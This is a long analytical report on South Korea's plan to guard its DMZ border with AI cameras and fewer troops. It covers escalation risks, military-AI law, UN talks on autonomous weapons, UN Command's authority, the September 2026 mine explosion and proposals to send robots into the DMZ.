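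Funding for the cameras, which lawmakers cut by 90 percent in November, is a more immediate problem for the border plan than the 50,000 GPUs.

### Could AI surveillance start a conflict?

Choi's analysis appeared in March 2026, before Ahn announced the cut, and covers military AI in general. She describes three ways military AI could lead to a conflict neither side intended. Imperfect software adds uncertainty, and commanders may act on a wrong prediction. Faster decisions leave less time to communicate with the other side. An enemy can also jam or attack the networks that AI systems rely on, and a strike meant to be limited can look like the start of an attempt to disable South Korea's defences. South Korea or the United States might then respond much more strongly than the attacker expected.

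South Korea is adding AI to the systems it would use to find and destroy North Korean missiles. Her most serious concern is that if North Korea's leaders came to believe these systems could eliminate their nuclear arsenal, they might use it early in a crisis. Fence cameras don't threaten missiles, so this part of her argument has little to do with the GOP line.

A wrong label from a border camera is also less dangerous than a wrong missile warning. If the software mistakes a deer for a person, a patrol walks to the fence and finds nothing. The danger grows when people on the other side are armed and close, and when the alert reaches someone who can order soldiers to shoot. In the summer of 2026, South Korea was already worried that North Korean activity along the DMZ might breach the armistice, according to DW's *South Korea airs concerns over North Korean border activity* (2026). Cameras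 there may record many North Korean soldiers who are only working.

In late July, the military mistook a US drone for a North Korean one during a joint exercise and raised its air-defence alert. The People Power Party accused the military of going as far as mounting an operation to shoot the drone down, the daily Segye Ilbo reported. Nothing in the report suggests AI was involved. The incident supports Choi's point that misidentification can trigger a military response, but it also gives the ministry a reason to want better recognition software.

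Choi herself makes the counterargument that AI monitoring of the DMZ could supply more accurate data and reduce false alerts that might provoke retaliation. She suggests it could also show whether both sides were keeping to an agreement, without inspectors having to visit. North Korea would have to accept South Korean footage as evidence, which seems unlikely now, though UN Command might find the recordings useful.

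Whether AI shortens decisions depends on what commanders do with the time it saves. A camera that detects a group at the MDL instead of at the fence gives them about half an hour more. They can use that time to check a second camera, call UN Command or broadcast a warning, or they can open fire earlier. Choi recommends that South Korea and the United States agree on common safeguards for military AI and, as far as possible, keep channels open to Pyongyang.

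Her argument about networks applies most directly to the troop cut. Suppose all the cameras in a sector fail at night. The cause could be lightning, a landslide or a North Korean team with wire cutters. Today an officer can ask the soldiers along that stretch what they see. With a quarter as many soldiers there, he may have to decide whether to raise the alarm before a patrol can check. Processors near the fence reduce the risk, because one damaged hub would not disable every camera on the line. Backup power, separate cable routes and a few soldiers with binoculars on each ridge would also help.

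### The charge that the cut is a concession

Koo also suspects a political motive. He writes that if the government is thinning its defences in the hope of better relations with North Korea, it is taking a dangerous gamble. He asks why the South alone should reduce its guards while the North fortifies its side of the border.

The timing gave critics some reason for suspicion. On 6 April 2026, the day before Ahn announced the 6,000 figure, President Lee expressed regret for drones that South Koreans had flown into the North. The *Korean Peninsula Update* (2026), from the US-based Institute for the Study of War, says the suspects were three civilians, an intelligence employee and two military officers, who allegedly sent drones across four times between September 2025 and January 2026. Kim Yo Jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, responded positively the same day.

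Earlier events make the charge that the government was trying to please Pyongyang less plausible. Ahn had begun describing his reform in September 2025. The defence ministry had planned AI-assisted guarding of the GOP line in 2022 under President Yoon, a conservative who took a hard line on the North, although that plan did not include the figure of 6,000. On 30 March 2026, a week before the announcement, a government official told Asia Economy that the military would speed up rebuilding its demolished guard posts inside the DMZ because North Korea was fortifying the area north of the MDL.

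The cut would also be an odd bargaining move. The ministry announced it without asking North Korea for anything in return, and it would not be complete until 2040. South Korean presidents serve a single five-year term, so Lee's successors would carry out most of the cut and could stop it if relations worsened.

Demographic decline is a solid reason to cut troops, but it does not fully explain the size of the cut. Jang Won-joon, a professor of defence technology at Jeonbuk National University, told Stars and Stripes that having fewer young people will inevitably strain a military that relies on manpower. He thinks better technology could also strengthen the alliance with the United States by improving South Korea's own surveillance. Neither point shows whether 6,000 soldiers are enough for the GOP line.

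Koo blames the shortage partly on earlier governments, which shortened military service to win votes, as he sees it. Arithmetic gives him some support. About 118,000 boys were born in 2023. If they served 21 months instead of 18, the Army could have up to

118,000 × 3/12 = 29,500

more conscripts at any one time, nearly twice the number that the ministry wants to remove from the fence. Some of the boys will be unfit or will serve in other ways, so the real gain would be smaller. The government could therefore keep more guards if it were willing to take another three months from every young man. It has chosen cameras and better-paid volunteers instead, a choice with obvious attractions at elections, though also for the economy and for the conscripts.

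The parties' dispute over defence began before the April plan and covers much more than the border. In February 2026 an opposition lawmaker said the armed forces were "attending to Kim Jong-un's mood". Ahn called this a betrayal of the military and demanded an apology, according to Asia Economy's *Minister Of National Defense Ahn Gyubaek Tells Opposition Lawmaker*. On 24 June Jeong Jeom-sik, the People Power Party's floor leader, called for Ahn's dismissal. He complained that the ministry was pushing through its overhaul without enough checking, citing the closure of the military counterintelligence command, the merger of the service academies and the use of private contractors, the Seoul Shinmun reported.

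On 3 August, Cho Bae-sook, a lawmaker from the same party, made a criticism more closely related to the outposts. She accused the government of disarming itself and mentioned the relaxed rules in border areas and the dispute over front-line guarding, according to the news agency Newspim. She may have meant the scandal over unloaded guns more than the plan for 2040, since the scandal was only weeks old.

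Voters' views of the cut are harder to judge, and more dramatic news has drawn attention away from it. In its preview of the October audits, iNews24 did not mention the outposts. It expected the People Power Party to concentrate on the mine explosion in the DMZ, policy towards North Korea, a possible deployment to the Strait of Hormuz and the academy merger.

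## Rules on military AI and the decision to fire

A border system can use AI to watch the fence and alert soldiers, to recommend what they should do, or to fire a weapon. The Army and defence ministry's announced plans for the GOP line cover only alerts, like the system already at the 22nd Division.

The ministry also wants to use AI in weapons and to advise commanders, but it has presented these plans separately from the fence. In *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation* (2025), a statement about a meeting that Ahn chaired, the ministry promised an "AI combat staff" to assist commanders and a steady supply of AI-enabled weapons. The statement did not mention border surveillance. Choi reports that the 2026 budget for AI in command, intelligence analysis, target identification and autonomous driving quadrupled to 142.7 billion won. She also lists a weapon from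 the arms maker Hanwha, due in 2029, that would use AI in flight to find targets and launch suicide drones at them.

No official document appears to link the surveillance network to weapons, but the ministry's plan for an "unmanned GOP security system" is worded loosely enough to allow it. Such a link would be technically possible, since South Korea tested a sentry robot with a machine gun in 2010.

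A network that only sends alerts can still lead to someone being shot, because the soldiers who respond are armed. A tired conscript who sees the word "person" flashing red at the top of a list may take it as a recommendation to fire, even though nobody designed it as one.

### South Korean law

South Korea's general law on AI, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to manage risks and ensure human oversight of "high-impact" systems, such as some used in health care and hiring. Article 4 exempts AI used only for national defence or security, as specified by presidential decree.

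The word "only" could matter for border cameras, because surveillance companies also have civilian customers. A company that sold the same software to the Army and to a shopping centre would have trouble claiming the exemption, while a version made for the DMZ probably qualifies. In either case, the Act regulates companies that supply AI and has no rule on when a soldier or a machine may shoot.

Stop Killer Robots (2018), an international coalition of campaign groups, wrote to the South Korean government asking for national legislation to prevent the development of fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. The Basic Act does not prevent their development.

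According to Choi, the National Assembly intended to introduce a separate Defense AI Framework Act in the first quarter of 2026 and pass it in the second. It is unclear whether lawmakers have introduced or passed it. Choi describes the act as a way to give military AI a permanent organisation led by the ministry, and mentions no limits on the use of force. The act might therefore speed up the adoption of AI without settling who may fire.

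The ministry has reorganised without the new law. Since 2 January 2026, its Defense Artificial Intelligence Planning Bureau has overseen AI policy and data strategy, and a new deputy minister has coordinated the use of AI in combat forces, logistics and information systems. Before that, the ministry, DAPA, the armed services and research institutes shared the responsibility, which Choi gives as a reason for slow progress.

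The government's AI action plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), also calls for a chief AI officer for defence and puts the ministry in charge of 23 of its 326 recommendations. It aims to buy military AI much faster than ordinary weapons, because a generation of AI lasts only three to six months. Faster buying would get better software to the fence sooner but leave less time for testing. It is unclear which of these officials would decide whether a weapon may fire without a person's approval.

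### Summits and votes

South Korea has helped lead diplomacy on military AI. It co-hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) with the Netherlands in The Hague in 2023, and held the second in Seoul in September 2024. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed the Seoul summit's "Blueprint for Action". The document holds that humans remain responsible and accountable for the use of military AI, but it is not legally binding.

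Support was weaker at the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries there signed the closing declaration. South Korea signed it, but the United States and China did not.

South Korea and the Netherlands sponsor a yearly United Nations resolution on military AI. A General Assembly committee adopted the third one on 30 October 2026 with the support of 171 states, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), an article on the South Korean government's website. The new version provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible use. In 2025, South Korea sent the UN its views on military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. It wrote that AI could transform surveillance and command, and that states should keep human involvement, judgment and control over the use of force.

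Austria and a group of other countries introduced the first UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and South Korea voted for it. Through that resolution, the Assembly asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and a second resolution in 2024 set up informal consultations (Kmentt, 2026, *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini Symposium*). According to the title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 163 states supported the 2026 resolution. It is unclear whether South Korea was one of them.

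South Korea would rather settle the matter under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In a paper for the convention's members, the Republic of Korea (2024) called the convention's expert group the most appropriate forum and hoped the UN consultations would help the group finish its work. A year later, the Republic of Korea (2025) praised the convention's flexibility and hoped the 2026 review conference would revive it.

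The General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority vote, but it cannot bind the states that vote against it. The convention includes the main military powers and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a rule. South Korea faces North Korea and depends on the United States, so rules that Washington has accepted have an obvious appeal.

South Korea spoke often at the expert group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) found that only South Korea, Russia and the United States had made ten or more statements by the final morning. It also counted 76 states in favour of negotiating on the basis of the group's draft, but it is unclear whether South Korea was among them. A government can speak often to strengthen a text or to weaken it.

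### The weapons convention in 2026

On 5 September, nearly 130 countries agreed on the expert group's text, which defines lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). By then the text had lost many of its safeguards. Yu (*US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, 2026) relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats reworked the text in the last 15 hours and removed a requirement that AI weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" way.

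The final report omits three restrictions on autonomous weapons that were in the June 2026 draft, according to 오세진 (2026), *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나*, in the weekly Hankyoreh 21. The draft banned the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects the user could not foresee and limit as the laws of war require. It also barred such weapons from substantially changing their targets or mission without a person's approval, and provided for a limit on how many attacks a weapon could carry out by itself.

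Some delegations raised serious objections to the ban on unforeseeable effects. Israel's delegates argued that the laws of war require a reasonable effort to estimate harm from the information available before an attack, not foresight of everything a weapon will do. The US delegation thought the ban repeated another clause. Türkiye's delegates said that nobody could expect absolute predictability from a system that learns, and Pakistan's replied that nobody was asking for it. Austria's delegates could not understand the late objections, because the ban had been in the draft for a long time without challenge.

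The final report also dropped the requirement that states be able to trace and explain what a weapon did. A University of Nottingham representative defined traceability as recording, keeping and reconstructing the system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. If a server clock were wrong, as one was in January 2022, investigators of a shooting might be unable to tell what the operator saw when he pressed the button.

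In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the wording on next steps became weaker during the review conference in November. A clear majority first backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol by 2028. By the early hours of Saturday, 21 November, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both terms, and by 3:30 a.m. they had been removed. The states then agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

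Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the outcome as a commitment to develop regulations by 2028. CNA's article of the same title (2026) adds that the agreement left open whether the regulations would be legally binding. Løvold, who favours a treaty, expects states that want binding rules to pursue them outside the convention. South Korea's position in the final bargaining is unclear.

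Even the stronger draft would have had little effect on the Army's present plans, because it covered weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, not cameras that alert a soldier. If the Army later connected the cameras to guns, neither the Basic Act nor the November agreement would require a person to approve each shot. The laws of war would still apply, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

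### Approving each shot

Supporters of human approval often cite accountability first. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), which the coalition delivered to the expert group in March, holds that nobody can be meaningfully accountable without meaningful human control. Such control requires the user to understand how the system works, and a conscript who approves the system's recommendations because they are usually right exercises little judgment.

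Pakistan's delegation distinguished between judgment and control, both of which approval should include. Judgment means asking whether a target is lawful and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. Control means being able to act on the answer, for example by calling off an attack. An operator who sees only a white blob and has three seconds to decide has control but little basis for judgment.

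Korea Peace Now's *Killer Robots and South Korea* (2020) argues on moral grounds that fully autonomous weapons remove empathy, conscience and care for human life from the decision to use force. 오세진 warns, more practically, that software trained to recognise riflemen may have learned to look for people holding something long and thin, and could attack a civilian with an umbrella or a crutch. Its developers may not discover the error until such an attack happens.

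The argument against waiting for approval to fire is that the short distances leave little time. Greater Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery. A shell that averages 400 metres a second covers 20 km in 50 seconds, and a drone flying at 100 km an hour crosses the 2 km from the MDL to the fence in 72 seconds. An officer who has to study a picture and telephone a superior may be too late to respond to either. The military is already planning for faster responses. Choi writes that its missile defences are to use AI to predict missiles' paths and manage interceptions automatically.

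This argument is much stronger for shells and drones than for people. Shooting down a shell kills nobody, and firing because of a software error usually kills nobody either. A person on foot moves slowly enough to give the guards several minutes to decide whether to fire, if the cameras spot him well before he reaches the fence.

One compromise lets a weapon fire by itself unless a soldier stops it within a set time. This saves time, but the weapon will fire if the soldier misses the alarm, whereas one that needs approval would not fire. A gun that waited only for a veto could have killed the swimmer of February 2021 on the beach, because soldiers missed both alarms.

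### A person at the fence at night

Suppose the system flags a person at the fence at 2 a.m. The thermal camera shows a bright shape with little detail. The person could be a defector, a civilian or a North Korean soldier.

Those descriptions overlap. The men who crossed in October 2012, August 2024 and October 2025 were both North Korean soldiers and defectors, so a uniform, or even a rifle, would not prove hostile intent. The civilian might be a South Korean heading north, like the man who climbed the fence in January 2022. The direction he came from is a useful clue if the cameras have followed him for long enough.

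A person the software marks as unknown could also be a South Korean soldier. As an invented example, suppose the cameras in one sector record people near the fence 2,000 times a year, almost always patrols and repair crews, and the software correctly identifies 99.5 percent of them as friendly. It would then mark ten South Korean soldiers a year as unknown. If one person a year really crosses from the North, ten of every eleven "unknown" people are the Army's own, and the eleventh is probably a defector. A gun that fired at everyone marked as unknown would be disastrous, even with software this accurate.

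The best evidence is how the person reacts when soldiers light up the fence and call to him over a loudspeaker. Within a minute or two, they can see whether he stops, raises his hands, runs or shoots. The laws of war forbid attacking someone who is surrendering, so an automatic gun would have to recognise surrender in the same blurred picture, even from a man too frightened to obey.

Waiting to shoot does little harm if the person at the fence is alone. At worst he gets over and troops have to search for him, which took 14 hours in a November 2020 case. If he is the first of a dozen armed men, a delay of a few minutes could get people at the outpost killed. But the control room can wake the outpost and send the quick-reaction team at once, before anyone knows who he is. Only the shooting has to wait, and soldiers who come under fire can shoot back without input from a computer. If the team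 is 15 minutes away, an operator could protect the outpost in the meantime with a remote-controlled gun, which would still leave the decision to fire to a person.

The hardest case is an attack at many points at once, with the cables cut. Operators could not examine every picture, and a remote-controlled gun without a connection would be useless unless it could fire by itself. An automatic gun would be most useful then, but smoke and broken cameras would also make its software least reliable. The Army could prepare by placing more soldiers near the fence, though the April plan would place fewer there.

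Human approval does not guarantee a good decision. In September 2013 South Korean soldiers shot dead a 47-year-old South Korean who ignored their calls to turn back as he tried to swim north across the Imjin River. Investigators could at least ask the soldiers and their commander what they had seen, how they had warned him and why they fired.

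## Robots inside the DMZ and the authority of UN Command

South Korea's Army can install cameras and reorganise its units on the GOP line largely as it likes, but it needs UN Command's consent for almost everything it does in front of the fence, including sending in a patrol or a robot.

### What the armistice allows

The armistice gives North Korea's commanders the same responsibility for the northern half of the DMZ as UN Command has for the southern half. It forbids hostile acts in the zone. Each side may send in up to 1,000 people at a time for "civil administration and relief". Everyone else needs authorisation from the Military Armistice Commission, a joint body set up to supervise the truce. The commission also decides how many civil police each side may have and what weapons they carry, and nobody may cross the MDL without its permission. North Korea withdrew its delegates in 1994,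 so UN Command's half of the commission now issues permits and investigates violations alone.

Most of the GOP line is just outside the DMZ, on ground that South Korea controls alone. The fence does not follow the legal boundary exactly, and where it runs slightly inside the DMZ, a new camera mast could need UN Command's consent. A camera on the fence can look into the DMZ without entering it, but a drone enters the DMZ as soon as it passes the fence.

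Guard posts (GPs) are also inside the DMZ. The Army plans to test its "smart unit" network at one GP and one general outpost (GOP) in 2027, 이 reported in Financial News. UN Command would have a say over the equipment at the GP but probably not at the GOP.

South Korea and UN Command have argued repeatedly over who has authority at the border. In December 2025 the South Korean military revised its internal rules on the land border to prevent accidental clashes. UN Command responded that the military demarcation line was under its authority, according to Lokmat Times' *UN Command says military boundary between two Koreas under its authority* (2025). By June 2026 they also disagreed about who should control access to the DMZ. This matters to President Lee's government, which wants to turn the DMZ into a "peace zone". According to Bosack's *Why Seoul still hasn't succeeded in turning the DMZ*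 (2026), officials at the 2026 parliamentary audits were frustrated by how little progress they had made.

### North Korea builds up to the line

In late 2023 Kim Jong-un declared that the two Koreas were "two states hostile to each other". The Korea Times (2026) reported that North Korean soldiers have strengthened barbed-wire fences, laid mines and put up anti-tank barriers along the Military Demarcation Line (MDL) since April 2024.

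In June 2026, South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff called these barriers a "clear violation" of the armistice. UN Command publicly disagreed. According to Park (2026), in *North Korea's border build-up opens a Seoul-UN Command rift*, UN Command wrote in a fact sheet on 23 June that the fence-building, road repairs and minelaying had all taken place north of the MDL. It considers such work legal there. DW reported that bringing "heavy weapons or drone capabilities" into the DMZ would be a breach, but UN Command had seen no sign of that.

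The 1953 armistice gives South Korea a better case than the fact sheet suggests. It ordered both sides to remove minefields and wire from the DMZ within about seven weeks, but neither side finished. UN Command's reading reflects decades of practice more than the original text. A strict reading would also be awkward for South Korea, which has its own minefields in the zone. Michael Bosack, a former deputy secretary of UN Command's part of the armistice commission, took the command's side, writing on X that he had seen "no evidence" that the North's work was hostile, The Korea Times reported.

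UN Command called laying mines south of the MDL "an automatic violation" and was still investigating reports that the North had done so. Yang writes in *UNC and Defense Ministry in Continued Dispute* that North Korean troops had reportedly crossed the MDL five times that year by late June.

### The brigade that Ahn said would not exist

In August, South Korean media reported that UN Command had created a brigade of its own. The brigade would combine the Military Armistice Commission with the battalion that guards the Joint Security Area at Panmunjom, the site of talks between the two sides. NewsTomato listed the brigade's reported tasks as issuing entry permits for the DMZ, investigating armistice violations and communicating with the North Korean army.

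On 14 August Ahn told reporters that he and General Xavier Brunson, the American commander of UN Command, had agreed not to create the brigade. He would not say when they had met. Newspim, however, quoted him as saying that they had agreed "probably" not to create it.

NewsTomato reported that UN Command described its plan as an internal reorganisation of existing resources, with no extra people and no new powers. The next day 이데일리 wrote that the command did not regard the merger as withdrawn. Ahn and UN Command could both be right if Brunson has dropped the idea of a formal brigade but still intends to put the two bodies under one commander, but it is unclear whether this is the case.

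Bosack called the plan "essentially an internal administrative reshuffle" in *North Korea tensions expose Seoul's uneasy relationship with UN Command* (2026). The Seoul Shinmun linked it to the dispute over access to the DMZ, which better explains why Ahn denied it so quickly. Even without new powers, a brigade that issued the permits would have made UN Command's control over South Korean soil more visible.

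UN Command's brigade, which would have handled Panmunjom, permits and investigations under an American general, is separate from the GOP security brigade that the Army described to parliament in October. The two are easy to confuse because both Korean names contain the words for "security brigade" (경비여단), as in 박's headline about the Army's unit. The Army's brigade will guard the fence under a South Korean corps, and Ahn's agreement with Brunson does not affect that plan.

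### The mine explosion of 21 September 2026

On the morning of 21 September, 18 troops of the 25th Infantry Division were working inside the DMZ near Paju, in the western sector, about 10 m south of the MDL. Fifteen of them were officers or sergeants and three were ordinary soldiers, according to 김 (2026), in *25사단 지뢰 추정 사고에서 대대장이 부상 당한 '과정'*.

The military had noticed changes in the ground nearby in September 2025 and suspected that North Korean troops had laid mines. UN Command wanted to inspect the spot, and the soldiers were clearing a new route to it, according to *Military says NK mine almost certainly caused DMZ blast, vows response* (Bahk, 2026). Two mines exploded, seriously injuring two soldiers and slightly injuring a third. One of the injured, the lieutenant colonel who commanded the division's reconnaissance battalion, lost a foot at the ankle, according to *'DMZ 지뢰 폭발'로 발목 절단된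 육군 25사단 중령* (윤, 2026), which cited the JoongAng Ilbo. Helicopters took all 18 to a military hospital.

Yu Yong-weon, a lawmaker from the opposition People Power Party, suggested the same day that the mine was North Korean. The Joint Chiefs replied that the mine had exploded away from the area where the North had laid mines, according to 이 (2026), in *북한 설치한 지뢰 폭발로 군 3명 부상*. A week later, they said the explosion was roughly 10 m from where the North was suspected of laying mines.

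The evidence suggests that the mines that injured the soldiers were North Korean. The soldiers' helmets and body armour carried traces of TNT and a brown material but no steel fragments. Bahk (2026) explains in *Questions remain over when NK mines were planted in DMZ* that South Korean mines typically scatter steel and can kill at more than 20 m. The military also had no record of laying mines there. On 29 September, investigators found an unexploded North Korean mine with a plastic case near the site. The National Forensic Service then compared fragments from the soldiers' bodies with North Korean mines found in the Imjin River, and found the same material in both.

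The mines' depth and spacing suggest that they had been laid there, although the military at first considered it possible that heavy rain had washed them out of the ground and carried them south. The unexploded mine was about 3 cm underground, and soldiers had seen another at a depth of 5 to 10 cm. The spacing between the craters and the recovered mine was also typical of a minefield, according to *Seoul concludes North Korea responsible for DMZ land mine explosions* (Jung, 2026). The military believes there were at least four mines, including the two that exploded.

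On 30 September Bahk reported that soil and roots around the mine suggested it had been there for more than a year. On 5 October the Joint Chiefs cited UN Command's assessment that it had been there for less than 12 months. Both estimates place the North's mine-laying close to September 2025, when the military saw the ground change.

UN Command announced an armistice violation on 30 September, after its investigators found an active North Korean mine south of the MDL. This finding deserves more weight than the Joint Chiefs' because UN Command had rejected South Korea's broader accusation three months earlier.

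Kim Jong-un's sister Kim Yo Jong called the incident an "obvious self-staged farce" and said North Korean soldiers had never crossed the border. She defended the fortification as an exercise of sovereignty and threatened retaliation if South Korean troops fired on North Korean troops. Hong Min of the Korea Institute for National Unification thought she mainly wanted to prevent South Korean countermeasures. North Korea does not seem to have commented publicly on the South's AI cameras or its plan to cut outpost troops.

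On 5 October South Korean soldiers removed mines from the area in coordination with UN Command. The Joint Chiefs demanded an apology and promised to go on clearing mines south of the MDL if the North did not.

### Ten metres

The North laid the mines deliberately, but it may not have meant to hit South Korean soldiers. Military officials told reporters that the North may have thought the spot was on its own side.

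The markers along the MDL are on average about 190 m apart, and many are hard to find after seventy years. Suppose a soldier can see one marker but not the next, and walks towards where he thinks it is. If his direction is wrong by three degrees, he will be off the true line after 190 m by

190 × tan 3° ≈ 10 m,

which is the distance at issue here.

Chun In-bum, a former commander of South Korea's special forces, told the monthly Shin Dong-a that the South, the North and UN Command each place the MDL differently. He expects more mine explosions unless they renegotiate the line. He distinguishes this case from the mines of August 2015, which he considers a provocation intended to kill. Three North Korean box mines exploded on the southern side of the DMZ that month, and one staff sergeant lost both legs and another lost a foot.

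The evidence from Paju fits his explanation, but it also fits a deliberate attempt to push the line south. The North's maps, or mines at several other places, could help distinguish between the two.

Some critics blamed a gap in surveillance. 오 (2026), in *9·19가 묻은 지뢰, 5년 뒤 터졌다*, relays a claim that the site went unwatched for about five years after South Korea withdrew from a guard post under the 2018 military agreement. Soldiers at a manned guard post might have seen North Korean soldiers digging. But the military noticed the changed ground in September 2025, so it had some surveillance of the site by then. It then took a year to get people there, and a better camera would not have shortened that delay.

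### Why the 25th Division?

At the Army's audit on 19 October, lawmakers argued over how the 25th Division was chosen for the operation. Park Sun-won of the ruling Democratic Party alleged that the military had first considered the 21st Division but switched to the 25th under political pressure. The party suspected Yu, the lawmaker who had suggested on the day of the explosion that the mine was North Korean. The opposition dismissed the allegation as a far-fetched political attack, 이 reported in Financial News.

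The 21st Division guards a stretch around Yanggu, far east of Paju. The move from one division to the other therefore probably meant inspecting a different site, since the 21st is unlikely to have cleared a path in another division's sector. The military could have had ordinary reasons for the change, such as fresher signs of digging or easier ground. It is unclear whether anyone outside the military influenced the choice.

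Even if someone did, that would not explain why the soldiers stepped on mines. The Army already suspected minelaying about 10 m away when it sent 18 people in on foot. How the unit checked the ground before each step, and whether it had equipment that could find a plastic mine, matter more for the next operation than which division carries it out.

### Kim Gyu-ha's proposal

On 14 October Kim Gyu-ha, the Army chief of staff, said he had told Brunson after the explosion that "robots and drones should go in instead" of soldiers. Kim said Brunson agreed and that they both thought the machines needed thorough testing first. *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson* (Bahk, 2026), which reports Kim's account, describes Brunson as the commander of US Forces Korea. His agreement matters more because he also heads UN Command, which would have to approve the missions.

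Kim warned that a drone or robot could stray across the MDL and cause an unintended incident. He acknowledged gaps in the technology and said the change would take time. The Army, the defence ministry, the Joint Chiefs and UN Command are studying how to use the machines safely. The Army is also considering testing them in digital replicas of the terrain before sending any to the border.

In December 2022 North Korea flew five drones into the South, and the South sent three north in response. UN Command found that both sides had violated the armistice, as Yang reported in *UN Command: Both North and South Violated the Armistice Agreement*. That finding is a precedent for other drones that cross the border. South Korea sent its drones on purpose in 2022, but North Korean soldiers who see one overhead cannot tell whether it strayed across by accident.

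A machine can stray because the wind pushes it, because it loses its radio link, or because someone jams the satellite signals that tell it where it is. Engineers can program it to stop before a set boundary, but the boundary has to leave room for error. If the machine's position could be wrong by *e* metres, and it travels at *v* metres per second and takes *t* seconds to stop, it must stay at least

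*d* = *e* + *v* × *t*

from the MDL. With an invented error of 5 m and a stopping time of 3 seconds, a drone flying at 10 m per second has to keep 35 m away. A four-legged robot walking at 1 m per second needs only 8 m, so it could just reach the site of the explosion, where the drone could not.

The safety margin also has to allow for disagreement about where the MDL runs. If North Korea places it 10 m further south than UN Command does, the robot needs a margin of 18 m to avoid a clash and can no longer reach the site. The drone could hover further back and view the ground at an angle, which might reveal fresh digging but not a mine under several centimetres of soil. A cable would be a crude but reliable way to keep a ground robot from straying, at least where there are few trees to snag the cable.

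The rule on "drone capabilities" in UN Command's June fact sheet is another obstacle. The command would call it a breach if the North brought them into the DMZ. It could authorise a South Korean drone for a particular inspection, but it would find regular flights hard to defend while denying them to the North.

### The machines at Yangpyeong

Kim made his remarks at a training ground in Yangpyeong, east of Seoul, where the Army was demonstrating how it wants to fight by 2040. Its Army TIGER+ programme combines soldiers with drones, robots and AI. The event featured 85 systems, some of them prototypes, according to The Straits Times' *Robots first, soldiers follow* (2026).

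Several could be useful in the DMZ:

- **Reconnaissance drones.** The Army flew 19 of them, of nine types. Some had multispectral cameras, which record several bands of light separately and can show disturbed soil or dying plants that look normal to the eye.
- **Uncrewed reconnaissance vehicles and four-legged robots.** They went ahead of the soldiers to look for threats. A legged robot can climb over roots and steps that would stop many wheeled vehicles.
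- **Combat engineering vehicles.** They moved through obstacles and dangerous ground before the crewed forces followed. They are built like tanks, so they suit a road or an open field better than a wooded slope, and UN Command might well object to them.

In the drill described in *Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill* (Bahk, 2026), the Army first sent uncrewed vehicles, drones and engineering equipment to check the minefield. Combat engineers then cleared a passage while attack drones covered them, and an uncrewed team went through ahead of the tanks. The clearing still involved people, and the Army was rehearsing a wartime attack, in which it could use smoke, explosives and heavy vehicles and did not have to stop 10 m short of a line.

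A robot would also have difficulty detecting the Paju mines. Ordinary metal detectors respond weakly to plastic mines that contain little metal. Ground-penetrating radar, which sends radio pulses into the soil and records the reflections, can detect plastic, but it also picks up roots and stones. In undergrowth like that of the DMZ, it would probably give many false alarms, and someone would have to check each one. A robot could still walk the route first and set off some of the mines, which would damage the robot instead of injuring a soldier. However, a heavier soldier who stepped a few centimetres to one side could still set off a mine on a path the robot had crossed safely.

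Bahk reports that Army leaders at the exercise acknowledged they were short of operators and still had trouble connecting the different systems. Each drone now needs its own operator, so flying 19 at once takes at least 19 people, or 57 in three shifts. The Army wants one person to supervise several machines. Until that works, robots will keep soldiers away from mines but won't free many of them for other duties.

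Since July 2026, the Army has been testing a squad that mixes soldiers and machines. It plans trials with a company in 2027 and a battalion in 2028, but has given no date for sending robots into the DMZ.

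## The October 2026 announcement of dedicated border units

The Army presented its new border units to the National Assembly's National Defense Committee on 19 October 2026 at Gyeryongdae, the military headquarters complex in South Chungcheong Province. The session was part of a period of about three weeks each autumn when Assembly committees question ministries and public agencies. Kim Gyu-ha, then the chief of staff, answered the lawmakers' questions.

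The Army said it would turn its "troop-centred" guarding of the general outpost (GOP) line and the coast into an "AI-based scientific guard system", 박 reported. It planned to do this by upgrading surveillance equipment and reorganising units, and the new border units are part of that reorganisation. They got little attention because lawmakers were arguing about the merger of the service academies and the mine explosion in the DMZ.

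The reform that Ahn Gyu-back showed the president in August already included guard brigades under the corps. In October the Army added an intermediate stage, the names of two divisions and a starting date.

### Groups first, brigades later

In the first stage, the Army will create GOP security groups (GOP 경비단), each belonging to one division. The first two will start under the 5th and 22nd Infantry Divisions on 1 October 2027, Armed Forces Day. In the second stage, GOP security brigades (GOP 경비여단) under the corps would take over the fence from several divisions at once. Hwang reports that the Army wants to assess how the groups work before forming brigades.

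Only the two groups have a date, but both articles open with the brigades, which could give the impression that brigades will be guarding the fence next year. According to 박, the Army drew up the two-stage plan in 2026, so it was less than a year old when lawmakers heard of it.

The names roughly indicate rank and size. In the South Korean Army, a colonel usually commands a "group" (단), which is comparable to a regiment and has a few battalions. The Army already has a dedicated coastal guard unit, the 23rd Security Brigade, which took over the 23rd Infantry Division's stretch of the east coast when the Army disbanded that division in 2021. The Army therefore has experience setting up such a unit, though a beach with roads behind it is much easier to guard and supply than a mountain ridge.

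### Why the 5th and the 22nd?

The 22nd Division holds the eastern end of the line, in Goseong, and the coast south of it. The 5th holds part of the central front, around Yeoncheon and the western side of Cheorwon. It is unclear why the Army picked these two divisions.

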